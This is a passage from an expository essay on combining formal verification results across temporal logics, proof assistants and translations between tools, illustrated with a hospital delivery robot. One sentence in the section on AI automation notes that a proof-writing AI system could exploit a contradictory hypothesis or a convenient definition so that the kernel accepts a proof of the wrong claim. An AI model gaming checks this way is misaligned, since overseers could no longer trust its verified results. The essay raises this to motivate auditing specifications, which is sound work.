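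A theorem can also cover infinitely many systems. In *Interactive Verification of Markov Chains*, Hölzl and Nipkow point out that verifiers such as PRISM check only systems of a fixed size. They used Isabelle to prove properties of two network protocols, one that assigns addresses without a central server and one that keeps users anonymous, and their method covers networks of any size. A hospital could similarly try to prove a collision bound for any number of robots, whereas a verifier like PRISM would need a new run for each fleet size.

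Using one expressive logic makes requirements harder to check automatically. The one-model view also puts every requirement into one language, but its users choose a language with an algorithm that can in principle settle any query on a finite MDP, given enough time and memory. No algorithm can decide every statement in a logic as expressive as Lean's. Someone has to find each proof, and a failed search doesn't show that the requirement is false.

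### LTL inside Lean

LeanLTL, a library by Vin and Miller, is a small example of embedding a language in a host logic. It represents a run as a "trace", which consists of a length and a state for each position below that length. The length is a positive whole number or infinity, so finite and infinite runs have the same type. A formula is a set of traces, so "and" is the intersection of two sets.

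States can contain numbers, and formulas can contain any Lean expression about them, so G(d ≥ 0.5) can refer to the distance itself instead of a label. An expression can also refer to the value at the next step, which doesn't exist at the end of a finite trace. The library therefore has a strong reading, under which a formula about a missing value is false, and a weak reading, under which it is true.

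One of Vin and Miller's examples concerns a number n that starts at 5 and is squared at every step. They prove in a few lines, by induction over time, that n is always at least 5. The user only has to think of using induction. The library's rewriting rules turn the temporal operators into statements about positions in the trace and prove the base case. A standard Lean tactic for nonlinear inequalities then proves that if n is at least 5, so is n².

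Some extensions of LTL allow certain kinds of arithmetic and still have automatic procedures. Vin and Miller point out that keeping the procedures automatic means excluding exponentials and trigonometric functions, which models of physical systems often need. For example, the equations of motion for a robot that turns corners contain sines and cosines.

To show that nothing changes when someone moves an ordinary LTL formula into the library, they define LTL a second time. In this version, a formula is a piece of data, and a function called sat evaluates it on a trace by the textbook rules. Another function, toLeanLTL, translates the formula into a set of traces. They then prove, for every formula f and every trace t:

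> sat t f ↔ (t ⊨ toLeanLTL f)

In words, f is true of t under the textbook rules if and only if t belongs to the translated set. They prove a similar theorem for LTLf, a variant of LTL for finite runs. Since each theorem covers all formulas of its language, the ward staff's two formulas need no separate proof that the translation preserved their meaning.

In a larger example, Vin and Miller model two traffic lights and the queues of cars in front of them. They make assumptions about when the lights switch and how many cars arrive, then prove that exactly one light is green at any time and that each light is green infinitely often. The second property has the same form as GF charged.

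The library doesn't yet cover the other three parties. Vin and Miller leave these additions for later: links to existing decision procedures, embedding proofs for the versions of LTL with arithmetic, and possibly operators for past time and bounded time. The insurer's formula has a bound of 1,000 steps, and the engineer's has a bound of an hour. A Lean user could define bounded operators, but would also have to prove the useful facts about them. LeanLTL treats time as a series of steps, and its traces don't include probabilities.

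### Programs as relations

The two versions of LTL in that theorem illustrate the two standard ways to embed a language in a host logic. In a deep embedding, formulas or programs are data, and a separate function gives them meaning. In a shallow embedding, each formula is its meaning in the host logic, like LeanLTL's sets of traces. *Unifying Semantic Foundations for Automated Verification Tools in Isabelle/UTP* (Foster, Baxter and colleagues, 2019) explains the trade-off. A deep embedding lets us prove theorems about the language's syntax but makes the host's proof tools harder to use. A shallow one gives direct access to those tools, and it can scale to large projects such as the verification of seL4, an operating system kernel.

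Isabelle/UTP is a shallow embedding that gives many programming and modelling languages a single kind of meaning. It follows Unifying Theories of Programming, a framework by Tony Hoare and He Jifeng in which a program is a relation between the values of variables before and after it runs. If x is the value before and x′ the value after, the instruction "add 1 to x" is the relation x′ = x + 1, with every other variable unchanged. Running P and then Q means that P can end in some intermediate state from which Q can start.

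Designers extend the framework to new kinds of system by adding variables for what they want to observe and "healthiness conditions" that exclude impossible behaviour. To add time, for example, they introduce a variable clock and require clock ≤ clock′. A relation that sets the clock back becomes false under this condition, so no behaviour satisfies it. Waiting for n units is the relation in which clock′ = clock + n and nothing else changes. Foster and colleagues prove that waiting for m units and then n is the same as waiting for m + n. Designers could add a variable for the delivery robot's total energy use in the same way, with the condition that it never falls.

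Laws that hold for all relations carry over to every such extension, so designers don't have to start again with each language. Foster and colleagues report a family of theories for event-driven programs that has five observation variables and seven healthiness conditions. This family supports a verification tool for Circus, a language for concurrent systems.

The choice of theory affects what a requirement means. Basic relations record only starting and final values, so a program that never finishes satisfies any claim about its final state. A robot that circles the ward forever would meet the requirement "after the delivery, the battery is above 20%". Richer theories can distinguish programs that never finish from those that do, but someone has to notice that the requirement needs a richer theory.

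### Discrete and continuous behaviour together

In *Temporal Type Theory*, Schultz and Spivak (2017) set out to describe discrete, continuous and mixed behaviour in one logic. Their basic object, a behaviour type, gives the set of behaviours that could occur in each window of time and specifies how a behaviour over a long window restricts to a shorter one. A statement holds over a window unless some part of the window refutes it.

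They use windows because some properties make no sense at a single instant. One of their examples is that a reading is never lower than it was five or more seconds earlier. No four-second window can violate this property, but if two of them overlap to cover six seconds, the combined window can violate it because the reading may be lower at the end than at the start. The logic therefore can't conclude that a property holds over a long window just because it holds over shorter ones that cover it.

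Their case study is an aircraft that has to reach a safe altitude, and its parts are of three different kinds. A collision-avoidance system signals "climb" below a threshold and "level" above it. The pilot passes each signal on after a fixed delay. The plane's altitude follows a differential equation, with a fixed rate of climb or none. The threshold is the safe altitude plus a margin. Schultz and Spivak prove that the plane is at or above the safe altitude at all times later than

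> delay + safe altitude ÷ rate of climb

Suppose the safe altitude is 900 metres, the plane climbs at 10 metres per second and the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond. The bound is then 95 seconds. If the plane is above 900 metres after 90 seconds, it will stay there, because it never descends. Otherwise it has been below 900 metres all along, so the signal has been "climb" for the full 90 seconds. The pilot's commands lag by 5 seconds, so the plane climbs from second 5 to second 95 and gains 900 metres. Like this example, the safety engineer's problem involves a digital controller, a sensor delay and continuous motion.

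Schultz and Spivak believe that all other temporal logics can be embedded in theirs, though they don't prove it. They also call their logic "wildly undecidable". They suggest that people could still use model checkers for narrower logics and import the resulting proofs at the end.

### Probabilities in a proof assistant

The insurer and the operator need probabilities, which take more groundwork because a probability applies to a set of infinite runs. In *Verifying pCTL Model Checking*, Hölzl and Nipkow did this groundwork in Isabelle. They constructed the probabilities for finite Markov chains, defined PCTL with rewards, and wrote down the standard checking algorithm. They proved that for every formula, the algorithm returns exactly the states in which the formula is true.

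For a fixed policy, this covers both the insurer's requirement and the operator's. The algorithm solves the same kind of equation as h = 0.00112 + 0.2h, which gave the collision probability in the corridor. Hölzl and Nipkow's version could not run directly as a program, and they did not intend it to compete with PRISM. The whole development was about 4,480 lines, most of them about Markov chains rather than PCTL.

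*Markov Models* (Hölzl and Nipkow, 2025) describes the October 2025 edition of their library, which now also includes MDPs and continuous-time Markov chains. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) builds on the library to verify algorithms that find good policies. That project would not have been viable without the library, but infinite sums and integrals still caused duplicate work because each proof also had to show that they were well defined.

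A different representation can save some of this effort. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (Hartmanns and Modderman, 2026) defines the probability of reaching a goal as a sum over the finite paths that lead there, which avoids most of the theory of infinite runs. Proving that these sums converge was the hardest and slowest part.

Much of what the hospital needs already exists, but it is split between two proof assistants. LeanLTL is in Lean and the Markov library is in Isabelle, and a theorem proved in one does not count as proved in the other. The parties would have to pick one proof assistant and rebuild the missing parts there.

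### ARIA's common substrate

Ammann wants a common substrate for the Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It would be broader than any of these libraries, because users could define and combine many modelling languages, including differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets, instead of being limited to one hard-coded language.

The substrate should allow state spaces that are neither finite nor discrete, and behaviour that is deterministic, random or left open. It should also handle uncertainty whether or not people can express it as probabilities. Ammann is betting on category theory, the mathematics of objects and the maps between them, because circuits, Petri nets and syntax trees are all diagrams in the category-theoretic sense, so one substrate could represent them all. Schultz and Spivak's logic is also based on category theory.

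Specifications would include probabilistic temporal claims and counterfactual queries. Ammann's example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. In the hospital, such a bound could limit how much more likely a patient is to be harmed if the robot makes its deliveries than if it stays at its dock. PCTL can't express this bound because its formulas compare a probability with a constant, not with the probability under another policy.

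The programme plans to deliver a reference definition of these languages, with exact semantics, operators for combining models and a library of results about what the combinations preserve. The proofs would go into a database where checking a new entry means checking its proof. ARIA has moved £18 million into this tooling from a cancelled plan to fine-tune AI models. The programme ends in late 2027, and the substrate is still a research goal.

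### Correct proofs about the wrong definition

A kernel checks that a theorem follows from the definitions, but it can't check that the definitions match what a party meant. The Isabelle work on rewards contains an example. Suppose the robot uses 9 Wh on 99% of its deliveries and gets stuck forever on the remaining 1%. Hölzl and Nipkow define the reward of a run that never reaches its goal as infinite, so the expected energy is infinite and the robot fails the operator's limit of 9.5 Wh. Hartmanns and Modderman count such a run as 0, so the expected energy is 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 Wh and the robot passes. Both definitions are legitimate, and Isabelle accepts theorems about either one.

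"Until" can cause a similar problem. In the LTL that Vin and Miller use, p U q requires p at every step before q becomes true. The version that Schultz and Spivak translate into their logic also requires p when q becomes true. "In the corridor until in the ward" is an ordinary requirement under the first definition, but nothing can satisfy it under the second, since the robot can't be in both places at once.

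They point out another pitfall in their translation. Their logic is constructive, so "p or not p" is not automatically true, and a proof that something exists must supply an example. The obvious translation of "until" is therefore unsound for standard temporal logic. To fix this, they require every basic statement to be definitely true or false, and they replace "there is a time when" with "it is impossible that there is no time when".

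Embedding the same logic in more than one way can catch some mistakes. Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, defines one deep and two shallow versions of a simple modal logic (a logic of necessity and possibility), and Isabelle's automation proves that the three agree. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL*, extend the method to statements about "every" or "some" individual. The extension needed much more machinery, including rules for renaming variables and a machine-checked proof of a classical theorem about reducing models to countable size.

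Agreement between two versions of the logic still doesn't show that either is the right one. Benzmüller and Kirchner deliberately use the same set of individuals in every possible world. If the worlds are read as moments and the individuals as people, this makes "for every person, the robot always keeps its distance" equivalent to "always, the robot keeps its distance from every person". But if people come and go, the first covers only those who are there at the start, while the second also covers visitors who arrive later. All three versions could therefore agree and still fail to capture a distinction that the safety engineer cares about.

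### What automation and AI can take over

Certificates can restore some of the lost automation. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) describes how an ordinary verifier, after small changes to its algorithms, can output evidence for its answer with moderate overhead. A separate checker, proved correct in Isabelle, then confirms the answer. This suits the insurer and the operator, but it doesn't yet extend to the general class of properties that includes LTL, so the ward staff would have to wait or find proofs another way.

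Ammann is hopeful about having an AI system learn certificates for neural network policies. A network is fairly easy to define in the substrate because it is a continuous function, but proving something about it directly may be intractable. For G(alarm → F dock), a certificate could assign each state a non-negative whole number that falls at every step while an alarm is pending. If such an assignment exists, the robot must eventually dock after an alarm. Training could find a candidate, and only the check would have to be trustworthy.

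AI systems can now also write long formal proofs. Embedding therefore takes much less human effort, because most of the work in a development like Hölzl and Nipkow's is proof, and the kernel catches errors in it. It is less clear how far this reduction in effort extends. Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, expects AI to change that, and lists how quickly the methods can expand to new domains as an open question. AI does not make an undecidable logic decidable, so a search may still end without an answer.

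Checking the definitions is harder to delegate. A system that has to produce a proof could exploit a contradictory hypothesis or a convenient definition of "until", and the kernel would still accept the proof. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up, and wants tools that help people audit them. Auditing them at least takes far less reading than checking the proofs. Hölzl and Nipkow's semantics for PCTL with rewards has eleven clauses, including the one that makes the energy infinite when the robot never arrives. The operator's expert would need to understand those clauses, the definitions they rely on and the robot's model, but none of the proofs.

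## Proved translations between logics

With proved translations, every party keeps using its own tools, so nobody has to rebuild a library in another proof assistant. The new work is to define each translation between languages and prove that it preserves meaning.

The main argument for proved translations is reuse. If the insurer's formula stays in PCTL, PRISM can still check it automatically and the insurer's experts can still read it. A proof about a translation also covers every formula the translation accepts. Vin and Miller's theorem linking the textbook rules of LTL to sets of traces is an example. The parties only need to prove the translation once, whereas they would need a new informal argument for each pair of results they wanted to combine.

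Translating between every pair of languages can require too many translations, since four languages already make twelve ordered pairs. Using one hub language reduces the number, but the hub must then be able to express everything the parties care about, which is the same difficulty a common language has.

### What a translation has to preserve

A proof that a translation preserves meaning needs a definition of "logic" that fits both sides. Goguen and Burstall gave one in *Introducing Institutions* (1984). An institution consists of:

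- signatures, which are vocabularies
- sentences, which are the formulas one can write with each vocabulary
- models, which are the things those sentences are true or false of
- a satisfaction relation, which determines which models make which sentences true

For LTL, a signature is a set of labels such as alarm and dock, and a model is a single run. For STL, a signature is a set of names for measured quantities, and a model is a signal. Engineers use "model" more broadly, for things like the ward staff's floor plan, which corresponds to a whole set of runs. Goguen and Burstall also require that a change of vocabulary preserve truth. If the ward staff rename "dock" to "charger" in both the formula and the run, this must not change whether the run satisfies the formula.

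A translation from a source logic to a target logic then has two parts that go in opposite directions. A map α turns source sentences into target sentences, and a map β turns target models back into source models. For every source sentence φ and every target model M′, they must satisfy this condition:

> M′ satisfies α(φ) if and only if β(M′) satisfies φ

Suppose the source language has the label `dock` and the target language has positions. α could translate `dock` as "the robot is within 10 cm of its charger". β would take a record of the robot's positions and return a run in which `dock` is true whenever the robot is that close. β goes from target to source because it then only has to discard the target model's extra detail. A map in the other direction would have to invent that detail, which can't be done reliably.

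### When a proof can come back

Suppose a party wants to show that premises Γ imply a requirement φ, but the best prover works in another logic. The party translates both, and the prover derives α(φ) from α(Γ). Cerioli and Meseguer studied this kind of borrowing in *May I Borrow Your Logic?* (1997). The condition above is not enough to guarantee that Γ implies φ whenever the prover succeeds.

To see why, take any source model M that satisfies Γ. If M = β(M′) for some target model M′, then M′ satisfies α(Γ) by the condition. By the borrowed proof, M′ also satisfies α(φ), so M satisfies φ by the condition again. This argument doesn't apply if M doesn't come from any target model. Borrowing is therefore safe if every source model comes from some target model. Otherwise, a borrowed result may still be correct, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

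Here is a small example where it goes wrong. Let the source models be signals that give the distance d from the robot to the nearest person at every moment. Let the target models be lists with one distance per second. β turns a list into a signal by holding each value until the next one. The source logic has two sentences:

- A: d ≥ 0.5 at every whole second
- B: d ≥ 0.5 at every moment

α translates both into "every distance in the list is at least 0.5". This satisfies the condition, because a signal that changes only at whole seconds stays above 0.5 at every moment exactly when it does so at every whole second. In the target logic, A's translation trivially implies B's, since they are the same sentence. In the source logic, A doesn't imply B. Someone could step within 20 cm of the robot after 3.5 seconds and be gone by the fourth. No list produces that signal, so the borrowed proof never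 considered it.

The same thing can happen with an ordinary verdict. If a party translates the robot's model before checking it, a "yes" covers only the behaviours that have a counterpart in the translated model. Extra behaviours in the translation do less harm, because they can cause a false alarm but can't hide a violation.

### Hets

Mossakowski, Maeder and Lüttich built the Heterogeneous Tool Set, or Hets, on this theory and described it in 2007. It contains a graph whose nodes are logics and whose edges are translations. A user writes each part of a specification in whichever logic suits it. To prove something about a part whose logic has no good prover, the user translates that part along the graph's edges into a logic that has one.

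Giménez, Moscato and colleagues (2014), in *HETEROGENIUM*, describe Hets as a proof manager. It records which goals have proofs and how the parts in different languages relate, but an external tool must prove each goal. Their own framework lets several tools work on the same goal. They tested it by rebuilding Dynamite, an existing prover for Alloy, a language for software designs. A user builds a proof about a design in a proof assistant, which relies on a translation into an algebra, and can have Alloy's own analyser look for a counterexample to the current step at any point. This can save the user from spending a day trying to prove something false. Dynamite involves more than one language, but Giménez and colleagues concede that it doesn't show how the framework would help with a system whose components are described in different logics, which is closer to the hospital's case.

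### Combining logics without translating them

Some pairs of logics have too little in common for a useful translation. For example, a logic for Java programs deals with integers that overflow and objects in memory, while a logic for vehicle motion deals with differential equations. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine two such logics without changing either.

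Teuber and colleagues combine program logics using an idea from SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a formula about several kinds of data can be true. Given a formula that mixes integers and arrays, an SMT solver passes the integer part to one specialised procedure and the array part to another. The procedures can cooperate because their theories meet the same few conditions, and general theorems guarantee that the combined answer is correct.

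The combined logics are dynamic logics, in which programs appear inside formulas. The formula [p] F is true in a state if F holds after every run of the program p from that state. Any logic of this form can be included if it meets some conditions. For example, it must be possible to change one variable without changing the others, and each program may depend on only finitely many variables.

Two operations then build larger logics:

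- Lifting adds standard constructs to a logic, such as choices, tests and loops, along with the proof rules for them. A logic that starts with nothing but simple assignments ends up with a full programming language.
- Combination joins two logics. A state of the combined system is a pair with one state from each, and new basic formulas link variables on the two sides. Anything already proved in either logic remains a theorem.

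Teuber and colleagues proved in Isabelle that all the rules are sound, so for a new pair of logics, one only has to show that each meets the conditions. They also proved that the combined rules are relatively complete under further assumptions, including that the two logics can exchange integers. This means proving facts about the combined system is no harder than proving facts about the two logics and their shared data.

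Their case study is a car approaching a stop sign, with a controller written in Java. One cycle of the combined program goes like this:

1. The Java method reads the distance and speed as whole numbers and chooses an acceleration.
2. The program gives the physical acceleration an arbitrary value, then tests that it equals the Java value after a change of units. Only runs in which the two agree continue.
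3. The car moves according to its differential equations for at most T seconds.
4. The new distance and speed go back to Java, rounded to whole numbers.

The theorem is that the car never passes the stop sign, however often the cycle repeats:

> safe start → [(control; drive)*] x ≤ s

Here x is the car's position, s is the position of the sign, and the star means any number of repetitions. The proof shows that every cycle preserves x + v²/(2B) ≤ s, where v is the speed and B the braking deceleration, so the car can always stop without passing the sign. At 10 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop.

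KeY, a verifier for Java, proved that the controller brakes when its formula requires it, even when integers overflow. KeYmaera X, a verifier for systems that mix software and motion, proved that the car then stays safe during the next T seconds. The remaining step was to show that the two results fit together, and the main obstacle was rounding. The Java formula treats the car as one unit faster and one unit closer than the readings indicate, which allows for the rounding error. A delivery robot with a software controller would need the same kind of argument about its distance from people.

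### Objections to the alternatives

Teuber and colleagues object to each of the more familiar ways of connecting languages. Common intermediate languages, such as Boogie, Why3 and Viper, work well when the original languages are similar, but none of them can naturally express a quantity that changes continuously according to a differential equation.

Embedding everything in a framework like Isabelle/UTP allows differential equations, but someone must first rebuild each language's semantics there. Its developers put considerable effort into doing this for programs with continuous motion. The car proof instead used the existing provers for Java and for motion unchanged.

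The third alternative is contracts, which state what each component assumes and guarantees. Teuber and colleagues object that someone must then argue, outside any logic, that the contracts combine correctly. A contract also usually allows more behaviour than the component has. This is fine for proving "never too close", but not for proving that the robot eventually docks, because the extra behaviour may include never docking. The tool PolyVer avoids the argument outside the logic by giving the whole system a precise meaning as an automaton. But it has no completeness theorem, so its users can't know in advance that its contract language is expressive enough for every safety property.

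The objection to embedding is about effort, which AI systems are reducing. The other two objections don't depend on who does the work.

Heterogeneous dynamic logic has no practical tool yet. Teuber and colleagues plan to develop their Isabelle work into one, since the car example was already too large to handle reliably on paper. The framework represents a program as a set of pairs of before and after states, which records which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. It therefore can't express the insurer's and the operator's requirements. The set of objects a variable can range over is also fixed, which is awkward for a hospital where visitors come and go. The usual workaround is to add a predicate for whether someone is currently there.

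### STL for moving systems

Differential dynamic logic, the logic behind KeYmaera X, describes the state in which a program ends. This can miss a violation along the way, such as a robot brushing past a patient before stopping at a safe distance. STL describes what happens along the way, but a monitor checks only one signal at a time. *A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems* (Ahmad and Jeannin, 2021) combines the two logics.

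In the merged logic, the program brackets can contain a timed formula. If p is the robot's controller together with its equations of motion, the safety engineer's requirement becomes:

> [p] G[0,3600](d ≥ 0.5)

The formula is true if every run of p keeps the distance for the whole hour. Each run must last at least as long as the formula's time window, so p must describe a full hour of operation. In Ahmad and Jeannin's example, when a car starts to skid, its traction control must switch on, and the wheels must slow below a threshold at some moment between 1 and 5 seconds later.

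They proved the rules sound and relatively complete, and their logic agrees with the older one on formulas without time. But it contains only part of STL, since it has no "until" and doesn't allow one timed operator directly inside another. Maler and Ničković's circuit requirement, in which a signal must settle and then stay settled, needs such nesting, although the engineer's half-metre requirement does not.

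### From Tamarin to ProVerif

Evidence of how a proved translation performs on a large scale comes from computer security. Tamarin and ProVerif both check protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages, against an attacker who controls the network. A Tamarin model is a set of rules that consume and produce facts, while a ProVerif model is a set of processes running in parallel. ProVerif is usually faster but can report attacks that don't exist. *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif* (Morio, Ivanov and Künnemann, 2026) translates Tamarin models automatically so that ProVerif can check them.

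The soundness theorem applies to a precisely defined part of Tamarin's language. Within that part, if ProVerif proves that a property holds on every run of the translated protocol, the property also holds on every run of the original, because the translation keeps every behaviour of the original. The translation may also add behaviours, so ProVerif can find an attack that is impossible in the original protocol.

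Much of the work went into subtle differences between the tools. A Tamarin rule can use up a fact, such as a one-time code, but entries in a ProVerif table can't be removed, so a naive translation would let the protocol use the same code twice. Morio and colleagues give every entry a fresh identifier and forbid using the same identifier twice. When they turned this restriction off, 20 of 256 comparable results changed from a proof to a false attack.

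Tamarin and ProVerif also differ on injective agreement, which roughly means that nobody can trick a participant into accepting the same session twice. ProVerif's built-in query for it allows some duplicates that the Tamarin formula forbids, so translating the formula into that query would have seemed correct but proved a weaker property. Morio and colleagues instead use two ordinary queries that together are equivalent to the formula.

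The translation was tested on 121 Tamarin models with 566 properties. ProVerif accepted the translations of 523 properties. Most of the other 43 properties refer to what the attacker knows in ways that the theorem doesn't cover.

| Properties with a definite answer from both tools | Agree | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without XOR | 237 | 1 |
| With XOR | 32 | 30 |

The single disagreement without XOR, on a model of a contact-tracing protocol, arose because the translator had to leave out four restrictions on the order of events. The translator flagged the model as incomplete, and ProVerif then found a violation that those restrictions may rule out.

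XOR combines two strings of bits, and applying it twice with the same string cancels out. An attacker who sees x ⊕ y and learns y can therefore recover x. ProVerif can't represent this cancellation faithfully, so Morio and colleagues offer only an approximation, with a warning, and exclude it from the theorem. In 19 of the 30 disagreements, ProVerif proved a property even though Tamarin had found an attack. In the other 11, ProVerif ruled out an execution that Tamarin had found. As in the example with distances once a second, the source has behaviours with no counterpart in the target, so a proof in the target doesn't establish the result in the source.

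The agreement outside XOR is impressive, and it also tests the translation program, which the theorem doesn't cover. But the figures come from a favourable selection. Morio and colleagues started from Tamarin's own examples and excluded 785 models, 327 of them because they use features the translation doesn't support. For 223 of the 523 accepted properties, there aren't two definite answers to compare, because at least one tool was inconclusive or ran out of time or memory.

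ProVerif was faster on 316 of the 344 properties where both tools finished, typically by a factor of almost seven. It also proved 13 properties on which Tamarin ran out of memory. The comparison exposed an error in ProVerif, and follow-up work with its developers found a related one. The developers have fixed both errors.

### Translation between proof assistants

If someone could translate the Markov chain library from Isabelle to Lean, the hospital wouldn't have to rebuild it. *ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tested whether language models can do such translations. No theorem guarantees that a language model translates correctly, but this matters less for proofs because the target proof assistant checks the result.

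The benchmark covers the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light. Five models each had one attempt per file, with no feedback from the proof assistant. The best of them, GPT-5.5, produced acceptable statements for 29.1% of files and acceptable proofs for 10.5%. Its rate for proofs was 29.7% on self-contained files and 5.2% on files that depended on existing libraries. Translating statements from Lean to Isabelle succeeded in 17.6% of attempts, but translating them from Isabelle to Lean, the hospital's direction, succeeded in only 4.3%. Stronger models have appeared since, and Wu and colleagues note that AI agents built for theorem proving may perform and fail differently.

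A more lasting problem is that a proof assistant can accept a translated statement that differs in meaning from the original. Wu and colleagues took 322 translated statements that Lean had accepted and tried to prove each one equivalent to a reference version. They succeeded for 174. The other 148 may still be correct, because the automatic proof search was limited. In 16 cases, however, the search proved that the reference implies the translation but not the reverse, as would happen if the translation were too weak. If a translation of the insurer's requirement changed 0.001 to 0.01, Lean would still accept a correct proof of the wrong limit. The translated statements therefore need an equivalence proof even when the proof assistant can check the proofs themselves.

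### Checking a translation on each run

Proving a translator correct for every input takes a lot of work, and some useful translators, such as ordinary compilers, will probably never have such a proof. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) proposes a theory in which every translation comes with a statement of how much it guarantees. The accompanying system, hurdy-gurdy, had 13 languages and 15 translations in July 2026.

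Each translation comes with a way to carry results back, so it can be checked on a particular program. The check runs both the original program and its translation, then carries the translation's behaviour back into the original language. The two behaviours must agree on a declared list of observable quantities. Mathematicians call this a commuting square because both routes around it lead to the same result.

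One such check used a program of two processor instructions, the first of which jumps to an address beyond the end of the code. The direct run halted at the next step because there was nothing there to execute, but the translated program didn't halt. The check reported the exact step and the quantity that differed. Three independently written translations contained the same mistake, so agreement between independent translations doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

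Squares can also be chained, but Kirsch requires the second translation to preserve everything the first reads on the way back. Without this requirement, both translations could pass their own checks and the route as a whole could still report a wrong battery level for the robot. This could happen if the first translation recovers the battery level from a field called h and the second is guaranteed to preserve only a field called g.

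A route is then only as strong as its weakest hop. Kirsch distinguishes four levels:

| Level | What the translation guarantees |
| --- | --- |
| None | nothing |
| Replay | the same input always gives the same output |
| Per run | the meaning is preserved on the programs checked so far |
| Universal | the meaning is preserved on every program it covers |

One of the system's routes starts with a C compiler, which has only the "replay" level, so the declared guarantee of the whole route stays at that level however good the later translations are. Checking the later translations on a particular program gives a stronger guarantee for that program, but only from the compiled code onwards.

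How much a proved translation matters depends on the verifier's answer. Suppose that, after a long series of translations, a verifier reports that the robot can come within half a metre of someone, and supplies the inputs that make it happen. The engineer can run the original model on those inputs. If the robot does come too close, the answer is right, even if every translator and the verifier were faulty. The engineer has to trust only the program that runs the model and the small amount of code that reads the result.

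A "yes" can't be tested this way, because it covers every possible input and no single run can confirm it. It depends on every translation preserving meaning for all those inputs and on the verifier being right, which certificates can help check. The parties mostly want a "yes", so they need the assurance that is harder to get. Even a "no" can be hard to replay for the insurer, since it generally takes a set of runs to exceed a probability of 0.001.

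AI agents wrote all of the system's code, including the interpreters, translators and Lean proofs, as well as most of the paper's text. No human checked whether the meaning of the code or the text was correct. Kirsch discloses this and presents it as part of the experiment, since the architecture is meant to remove the need to trust whoever wrote a translation.

About 1,250 lines of Lean prove the core of the theory, including the theorem about chaining squares, the fact that a route keeps the guarantee of its weakest hop, and the results about replayed counterexamples and universal answers. These theorems are about translations in general, not the Python code that performs them. They also assume, among other things, that each interpreter matches the official meaning of its language and that the formula given to the solver correctly represents the translated program for all inputs. The system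 supports the first assumption by comparing the interpreters with independent simulators, and the second by testing samples.

The theory covers programs that have exactly one finite behaviour for any given inputs. It therefore can't yet handle GF charged, which concerns infinite runs, or an MDP, where the same action can have several outcomes.

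## Separate tools with recorded assumptions

The recorded-assumptions approach needs no translation between the hospital's four languages. Each party verifies its requirement with the tool best suited to it, and a shared record lists what each result depends on. The record can also hold evidence that no verifier produces, such as test results, code reviews and maintenance schedules. Engineers need this because they rarely verify an entire system formally. They prove what they can, test the rest, and need to track how the proofs and tests fit together.

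### Many provers for one question

Results are easiest to combine when all the tools work on the same question. In the Why3 platform, a user writes a requirement once, in a first-order logic with data types and recursive definitions. Why3 can then pass it to over a dozen solvers and proof assistants, according to *A Formalization of Core Why3 in Coq* by Cohen and Johnson-Freyd.

Why3 breaks its work into proof tasks. A task is a list of definitions and assumptions that ends in a goal. Most provers can't read a task as it stands, because their logics lack some of Why3's features. The solver Z3, which Bobot, Filliâtre and colleagues (2011) use as their example in *Why3*, has no polymorphic types, such as "list of anything", and no inductive predicates, which are predicates with a rule for each case. Why3 therefore has a configuration file for each prover, called a driver, which lists the transformations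 to apply. The driver for Z3 does the following:

1. It expands simple definitions and replaces inductive predicates and data types with ordinary functions and axioms.
2. It removes the polymorphic types.
3. It maps Why3's integer addition to Z3's built-in addition, and drops axioms that Z3 already knows, such as the rule that order doesn't matter in a sum.
4. It gives the text patterns for reading the result. If Z3 prints "unsat", Why3 counts the goal as proved.

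The choice of prover can matter a lot. In an example about sorted lists, the solver Alt-Ergo instantly proves that the list 1, 2, 3 is sorted. Proving that any sorted list starts with its smallest element needs induction, so Bobot and colleagues do it by hand in the proof assistant Coq.

The user must trust both the solvers' answers and the transformations, which total more than 17,000 lines of code. Garchery (2021), in *A Framework for Proof-carrying Logical Transformations*, calls the use of a transformation correct if the original task is valid whenever all the resulting tasks are. One of Why3's transformations broke this rule. It splits an assumption of the form "A or B" into two tasks, one that assumes A and one that assumes B. Given the true assumption that every type has either at most one element or more than one, it produced one task assuming that every type has at most one element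 and another assuming that every type has more than one. Each assumption is contradictory on its own, so a prover could prove any goal from it.

Garchery found the error while building a system in which transformations produce certificates. On a test with 800 variables, the transformation took 25 seconds and a simple checker took another 0.35 seconds. A second checker, which uses a proof assistant and so gives a stronger guarantee, took 660 seconds for just 100 variables. The certificates covered only some transformations and did not yet cover the removal of polymorphic types, a step Z3 needs.

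Cohen (2025), in *A Foundationally Verified Intermediate Verification Language*, has since proved several of the transformations correct in Coq. Cohen estimates that someone who verifies a C program with Why3, a front end and a solver has to trust between 500,000 and a million lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a verifier built inside a proof assistant. The larger amount of code provides more automation. *Formal Proofs of Tarjan's Algorithm in Why3, Coq, and Isabelle* (2018) compares proofs of one algorithm in three systems. Isabelle's users have to trust only its kernel, not the automatic provers, but Isabelle is significantly less automated than Why3.

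Why3's results are simple to combine. Every prover gets a version of the same goal, so one proof is enough, and if two provers return contradictory results, there is an error somewhere. The hospital's verifiers, however, check different requirements. A positive result from Storm about energy can't make up for a missing one from PRISM about collisions, so the hospital needs all four results and a record of what each one depends on.

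### Frama-C and the first violation

Frama-C, a platform for verifying C programs, keeps such a record. Correnson and Signoles (2012), in *Combining Analyses for C Program Verification*, explain it with a short program that adds the numbers from 1 to 10 to get n = 55. It then fills the first n places of a 100-place array with results from an outside function, which supposedly always returns values with some property P. The program should never write outside the array, and all n values should have property P.

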